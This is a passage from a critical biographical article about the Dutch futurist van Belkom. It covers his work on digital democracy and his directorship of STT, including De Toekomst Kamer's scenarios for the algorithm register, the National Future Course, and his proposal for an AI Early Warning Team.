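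For the opinion stage, vTaiwan uses Pol.is, a program in which people vote on each other's short statements. An algorithm groups participants who vote alike and highlights statements that several groups support. If 90% of taxi drivers but 10% of Uber drivers back one statement, and 70% of both back another, the algorithm ranks the second higher. In the debate on Uber, Pol.is found four groups: taxi drivers, Uber drivers, Uber passengers and other passengers. The groups agreed more than expected, and the government adjusted its rules.

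Van Belkom admires vTaiwan mainly because it is formally part of political decision-making. But by his own description, the process begins only when a government body agrees to take on the problem, so ministries can keep out the questions they like least. Most of the 26 or more cases concerned the digital economy. He also points out that Pol.is requires people to read and write well. His other example, Iceland, shows why a formal link to decision-making matters. Twenty-five elected citizens drafted a constitution in four months with help from the public online, but parliament did not adopt it.

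The results of his voting guide were not encouraging either. Only 9% of users thought technology could help people most by increasing their say in government decisions, which he had not expected. In the book, he attributes this to many people disliking traditional participation. Yet direct influence on state affairs, which is hardly traditional, attracted only 13%.

### Eight recommendations

Van Belkom sketches four democracies in 2050, depending on whether governments or companies hold the power and whether they use it to control citizens or to strengthen them. In the worst, algorithms replace elections. Even in the friendliest, the European Parliament makes online participation compulsory without asking citizens first. From these scenarios and his cases he draws eight recommendations for governments:

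| Recommendation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Take dissatisfaction seriously | Involve people who have given up on politics in designing new tools |
| Have faith in citizens | Be open to citizens without demanding the same of them |
| Leave Big Tech out of it | Let local companies build the tools, but not manage them |
| Provide a formal framework | Follow up what participants contribute |
| Organise participation as a process | Let people join at the start as well as the end |
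| Make inclusivity the norm | Adapt the technology to its users |
| Don't place blind trust in technology | Always keep an offline route |
| Be imperfect | Present unfinished plans that people can still improve |

Several of these recommendations agree with the six conditions in the Rathenau Instituut's *Online meebeslissen*, a Dutch study of online participation, which include giving participants feedback and mixing online and offline methods. The institute considers a concrete agenda and clarity about the process and its purpose most important. These are harder to combine with van Belkom's last recommendation, because an unfinished plan invites more ideas but makes it harder for officials to tell people what their contribution can change.

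His own ideal resembles the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with support in place of money. Citizens and government would both submit proposals, and any that attracted too little support would go no further. This would give participation consequences, but it would give whoever takes part a veto. If turnout were as low as in Paris, a small and well-educated group could block a law that protects people who never log in. Van Belkom describes this inequality well, but his offline meetings and short explanatory videos would probably reduce it only a little.

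The book had reached a third printing by January 2023, and The Next Speaker later reported a fourth. Critical discussion of it is hard to find. All five people who praise the book in its opening pages had advised on the voting guide or commented on the manuscript.

### The Participation Academy

Van Belkom said the book would have real impact only once something changed. In January 2023 STT announced that he wanted to set up a Participatie Academy with VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. The academy would teach administrators and civil servants how to organise digital participation and which tools to use.

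He already knew the association. VNG's *De toekomst van de Digitale Democratie* (2021) records that he spoke at an event on digital participation in November 2021. The idea was not entirely new, since a "DiA Academy" was already offering lectures on the subject, according to *Provinciedeal Digitale Participatie* (2021). But municipalities still wanted practical guidance and more contact with each other, and VNG's *Digitale participatietools in de praktijk* (2023) contains advice to provide both and to avoid bulky publications. There is no public trace of a course or an opening after the announcement, however, and the academy probably never got beyond a plan.

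## Director of STT, from 2022 to December 2026

Van Belkom had become director of STT by the autumn of 2022, apparently succeeding Patrick van der Duin, though the exact date is unclear. In a survey that autumn, STT's member organisations remarked that the foundation was making itself more visible under "the new director". The first programme he signed as director, in January 2023, included the Participation Academy. STT's annual report for 2025, dated March 2026, carries his name, and there is no sign that he had left by December 2026.

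### From books to public projects

STT had hired an agency, Mountainview Research, to survey its members through interviews and a questionnaire. The members praised the studies for their independence and long horizon, but felt that the real work began when a book came out, and wanted help applying it. Only half had ever consulted STT about methods, and a quarter did not know they could. At a workshop in December 2022, members suggested shorter studies, summaries and a "Blinkers Award" for organisations that ignore the long term. They also warned STT to stay out of consultancy and urged it to keep describing futures that run against its members' commercial interests.

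Van Belkom took up much of this advice, but he also looked beyond the members. He writes in *Impactprogramma 2025-2026* (2024) that STT's publications reach only part of society, so the foundation should build different platforms for different groups. He continued the studies, on subjects such as water and human contact, and added the voting guide on technology, a think tank for parliament and an online course. He also limited some studies to twelve or fourteen months instead of eighteen, to leave more time for spreading the results. Both of his own studies for STT had taken about eighteen months. He argues that this length allows for depth, but that the subject keeps growing until the researcher loses the overview, and that everything stops if the researcher falls ill.

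STT has to do all this with a very small office:

| | 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant, education ministry | €239,000 | €267,000 |
| Yearly grant, economic affairs ministry | €163,000 | €163,000, with a new grant cycle due |
| Researchers | 3 | 3 |
| Director and support staff, in full-time posts | 3.1 | 2.6 |

STT receives contributions from its members in addition to the grants. Its permanent staff has not grown with the new projects, and van Belkom planned to rely more on interns, freelance editors, designers and outside researchers. He also ended STT's support for the Netwerk Toekomstverkenningen, a circle dating from 1974 for people interested in futures studies. He thought it offered STT too little and had too little impact on society.

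He explains what he means by impact in a short policy paper, *Maatschappelijke impact bij STT* (van Belkom, 2025). The Dutch Research Council defines it as cultural, economic, industrial, ecological or social change that results at least partly from research. Van Belkom narrows this for STT to a single change, which is that decision-makers should routinely weigh the long-term consequences of technology for society. Four aims lead up to it:

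| Aim | What should change | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | People take a more informed and nuanced view of technology | Online clicks, participants, references in the media |
| Inspire | People help to develop speculative scenarios | Visitors, mentions in parliament, diversity of participants |
| Advise | Organisations make better informed choices | Meetings, commissions, partnerships |
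| Activate | People act on what they have learned and spread it | Political parties taking part, references in strategy documents |

The paper relies on a Theory of Change, a model that traces how money and staff lead to activities, then to effects on an audience and finally to a change in the system. Van Belkom reasons that if each step plausibly leads to the next, STT can show that it is reaching its goal without measuring the last step, which is the hardest to measure. This argument depends entirely on the links between the steps, and the paper offers no evidence for them. Van Belkom also writes that impact goes further than clicks, yet clicks come first in his list of indicators. He sets no targets or starting values, so it would be hard to tell from these indicators whether STT was failing.

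References in policy documents are probably the most informative of his measures, and by that measure STT had some success in 2024. It worked with five ministries on a scenario study of biotechnology, which two members of the government then presented to parliament.

### De Toekomst Kamer and the algorithm register

STT launched De Toekomst Kamer ("The Future Chamber") on 28 March 2024 in Nieuwspoort, the press centre of the Dutch parliament. The name plays on that of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer. According to Just Peace The Hague's *De Toekomst Kamer Launch* (2024), the reasoning behind De Toekomst Kamer is that politicians have to prove themselves within four years, while the effects of their choices can last much longer.

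Staff from the more than fifty organisations in STT's network use the platform to write short scenario studies together, following a standard procedure. STT then offers each study, without being asked, to the relevant parliamentary committee, hoping that members of parliament will put the study's questions to the cabinet. Van Belkom calls the participants independent outsiders, but they include government bodies and companies affected by the policies they examine.

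The first study examined the government's algorithm register, a public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use. The government launched the register in early 2022, and it had about 1,000 entries by September 2025, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). De Toekomst Kamer sketched four ways the register could develop. Barbara Kathmann, who chaired the committee for digital affairs and had agreed to speak at the launch, welcomed the study. Members could now ask the minister which scenario current policy was based on.

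On 17 April 2024 the committees for digital affairs and finance debated algorithms with two state secretaries (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2024). Members asked one of the state secretaries, Alexandra van Huffelen, to respond to the scenarios, and she replied on 12 June in *Reactie op de Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek over het algoritmeregister* (van Huffelen, 2024).

| Scenario | What it would add | Van Huffelen's reply |
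|---|---|---|
| Algorithm database | More technical detail, for experts | Users manage well with the present descriptions, but more detail may follow |
| "Postbus 51" for algorithms, after a former government information service | An explanation for citizens of what the algorithms mean | The register partly does this, and the government is considering a duty to explain an algorithm's role in individual decisions |
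| Registration system | A check by the data protection authority before use | It matters more that authorities use algorithms responsibly and test them in time |
| Citizen involvement | A check by citizens' councils before use | Citizens' views are very important, and she already organises dialogue sessions |

In reply to Kathmann's question, Van Huffelen did not choose one scenario but concluded that existing policy matched elements of all four, and that their value lay partly in the combination. The last two scenarios would have let an outside body examine an algorithm before an authority could use it, but she did not adopt this idea.

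Van Belkom describes the government's written reply as extensive, although it is less than two pages long. The reply contains no change of policy, but the platform obtained it within eleven weeks of its launch. In January 2025 members of parliament asked the government to explore a legal duty to register algorithms, but there is no evidence that the scenarios prompted this request.

Van Huffelen also thanked STT for its "advice". De Toekomst Kamer officially only asks questions and doesn't give advice, but her word is understandable because advising is one of the four aims in van Belkom's paper. STT planned four more publications or closing events for the platform in 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether any of them drew a similar reply.

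### The National Future Course

De Nationale Toekomstcursus, the National Future Course, grew out of a session that van Belkom led in 2022 at Brave New World, a yearly conference on technology, art and science. He used a test of "futures consciousness" by researchers in Turku, Finland, which covers five dimensions, including how people view time and whether they believe that their actions affect the future. He told Corine Spaans (2024), in *Future thinkers*, that people resisted the questions because they wondered what a poor score would mean about them. He decided that teaching the skills might work better than testing for them. The idea of a national course came from the conference's founder, Alexander Mouret, who asked whether there shouldn't be one on the future, like the one on AI.

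The course teaches what Van Belkom calls *futures literacy*, the ability to deal with an unpredictable future by preparing for possible outcomes and working towards desirable ones. His examples range from a person with money troubles who starts to save to a public works agency that asks what bridges people will need in thirty years. The concept is so broad that almost any planning counts, which makes the course accessible but leaves it unclear when someone has become futures literate.

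He developed the plan with Roanne van Voorst, a futures anthropologist and president of the Dutch Future Society, and Tessa Cramer of Fontys, where he had once done research. A group of futures thinkers made nine modules, which lead from awareness to practical skills such as imagination, mental time travel and coping with uncertainty. The contributors worked without pay, and the interior ministry provided part of the funding. The course is free and ends with a certificate. Technology is part of all its subjects, so van Belkom chose not to mention it explicitly.

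The members surveyed in 2022 had wanted an academy where professionals could learn futures research, but Van Belkom opted for the general public. Van Voorst had a good argument for this choice, namely that the people who think about the future for a living are mainly white, older and highly educated.

The course went online on 30 October 2024, and its makers celebrated the official launch four weeks later at a museum in Eindhoven, with talks by van Belkom, Cramer and others, as Next Nature's *De Nationale Toekomstcursus* (2024) announced. To publicise the course, they had commissioned a survey of 502 young people aged 12 to 18. According to STT's *Lancering De Nationale Toekomstcursus* (2024), 70% thought the government had influence on the future, and 57% thought companies did, but only 32% thought their parents did and 26% thought they did themselves. STT's headline was that most young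 Dutch people felt powerless. The figures support this only loosely, because a fourteen-year-old who thinks the government has more influence is right and may not feel powerless.

Neither the press release nor van Belkom's paper of January 2025 gives the number of participants, and even a high number would not show that they had learned anything. Testing participants before and after the course with the Finnish test might have shown this, but that test had put off his audience. Spaans took the course and published an account of it, *Understanding the future begins with knowing yourself* (Spaans, 2024). She writes that it taught her to be open to what is coming and to let go of assumptions, but she was still wondering how to put this into practice.

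A free online course also tends to attract people who already care about its subject. The voting guide and the National Future Quiz, the course's offshoot for politicians, had the same problem. On 30 September 2025, a month before the parliamentary election, six members of parliament competed in Nieuwspoort to be named the most future-conscious among them. Before the quiz, a group of thinkers gave them a manifesto with ten principles for policy that takes the future into account. Marieke Koekkoek of the pro-European party Volt won. Van Belkom called it a relief that the six agreed on so much. He said in STT's *Marieke Koekkoek is meest Toekomstbewuste Kamerlid van 2025* (2025) that newspaper headlines suggest the differences between parties are unbridgeable, but that the parties can agree on substance. Politicians who accept an invitation to a quiz about the future are likely to care about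 it already, though, and none of the six came from Geert Wilders's PVV, then the largest party.

### A planning bureau and a horizon scan

Two larger plans have produced fewer results so far. The Netherlands has three state planning bureaus, which study the economy, the environment and social life. Van Belkom thinks they neglect technology's influence on society. In the programme for 2025 and 2026, he promised to investigate whether the country needs a Planning Bureau for Technology, how it should work and whether STT could take on the role. Such a bureau might advise the existing ones and comment on policies such as the national technology strategy.

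The gap is smaller than he suggests, because the Rathenau Instituut already studies how technology affects society and informs parliament about it. STT was also a poor judge of the question because it had an interest in the answer. A month after the programme appeared, van Belkom's paper on impact listed the bureau among STT's long-term ambitions. An office with three researchers would have to grow considerably to fill the role, and paying members would fit awkwardly into a body that assesses government policy. It is unclear what the investigation concluded.

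Horizon Scan 2055 is a study of emerging technologies. Organisations often ask STT which ones they should watch, and van Belkom answers that it depends on who is asking, since the same application can help one group and harm another. The researchers therefore planned to involve people from different parts of society and ask them which problems matter and what a technology could do for them. This would include people his study of AI had left out. STT intended to finish the scan within the same two years, but its findings also remain unclear.

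### Talks and public role

Van Belkom has become the public face of STT, increasingly so by his own account. Current affairs programmes including VPRO's *Tegenlicht* and the news broadcasts of NOS and RTL have asked him for comment. The Next Speaker offers three lectures by him, on democracy, AI and thinking about the future. The AI lecture largely overlaps with his books. His book on democracy led to invitations from the association of water boards and from the four largest Dutch cities, which wanted to involve citizens more but did not always know how. There appears to be no public record of doctoral research by him.

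His statements in 2025 were mostly about how politicians deal with technology. When the third voting guide came out, for example, he commented on the parties' views of AI. The fullest source for his own view of AI policy is an opinion piece he wrote for the engineering magazine *De Ingenieur* and reprinted as the foreword to the programme for 2025 and 2026.

### The case for an Early Warning Team

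Van Belkom opens the piece with the fear that pupils will let ChatGPT do their homework. To him, this shows that society starts to think about a technology only once people are using it. Yet scientists were already working on machines that answer questions in 1964. A picture of one design, the Answer Machine, shows a girl doing her homework in front of a large screen. She asks who invented the phonograph and when, and the machine answers that it was Thomas Edison, in 1877. It also finds pictures, sounds and films. Van Belkom concludes that people essentially had sixty years to decide how they wanted to relate to this technology.

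The previous Dutch government had planned a Rapid Response Team for AI, a group of IT experts who could react quickly to new developments. Van Belkom objects that even a rapid response comes too late, because by then the developments can no longer be undone. He would prefer an Early Warning Team with the power to stop applications that may do harm. He does not believe that such a team would have allowed the government's fraud detection system.

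The Answer Machine is a weaker example than it looks. Van Belkom writes that history teaches us that a vision becomes reality sooner or later once someone has brought it into the world. But people remember the visions that came true. Someone looking ahead in 1964 would also have found plans for cities under the sea and holidays on the moon, and could not have known which vision to prepare for. His claim also seems to conflict with STT's principle that the future is open.

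The picture also shows little of the trouble that chatbots have caused. As van Belkom points out, the Answer Machine looked up answers that people had stored in it. It could not invent a source or write a convincing essay full of mistakes. Sixty years of debate about it might have prepared schools for pupils who look everything up without preparing them for convincing falsehoods, the main difficulty with chatbots.

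The British scholar David Collingridge described this general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so widespread that change is slow and expensive. Van Belkom stresses the drawbacks of waiting but says little about the problem of acting early, before the effects are known.

The philosopher Eline de Jong of the University of Amsterdam has proposed a way to deal with this ignorance. According to Engineers Online's *Ethische vragen over nieuwe technologie moeten met ontwikkeling meegroeien* (2026), she argues that people should ask ethical questions about a technology from the beginning but need not answer them all at once. Her argument supports the warning half of van Belkom's proposal more than the power to forbid. It also resembles his Ethical Scrum, in which a team returns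 to the moral questions in every round, an advantage that a single early verdict would lose.

His case is much stronger for particular uses of a technology, such as the fraud system. A team with access to the design could have objected to treating nationality as a sign of risk before officials switched the system on, without having to foresee the future of AI. It is easy to say in hindsight, though, that the team would have done so. De Toekomst Kamer's third scenario, with a check by the data protection authority, would have worked in much the same way. The EU's AI Act also bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

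Van Belkom does not explain who would appoint the team, how likely or serious a harm must be before it steps in, or whether a developer could appeal. These details matter because forbidding something useful also does harm. He made this point in 2019 in the scenario *Game Over*, in which people die because of a ban on automated decisions.
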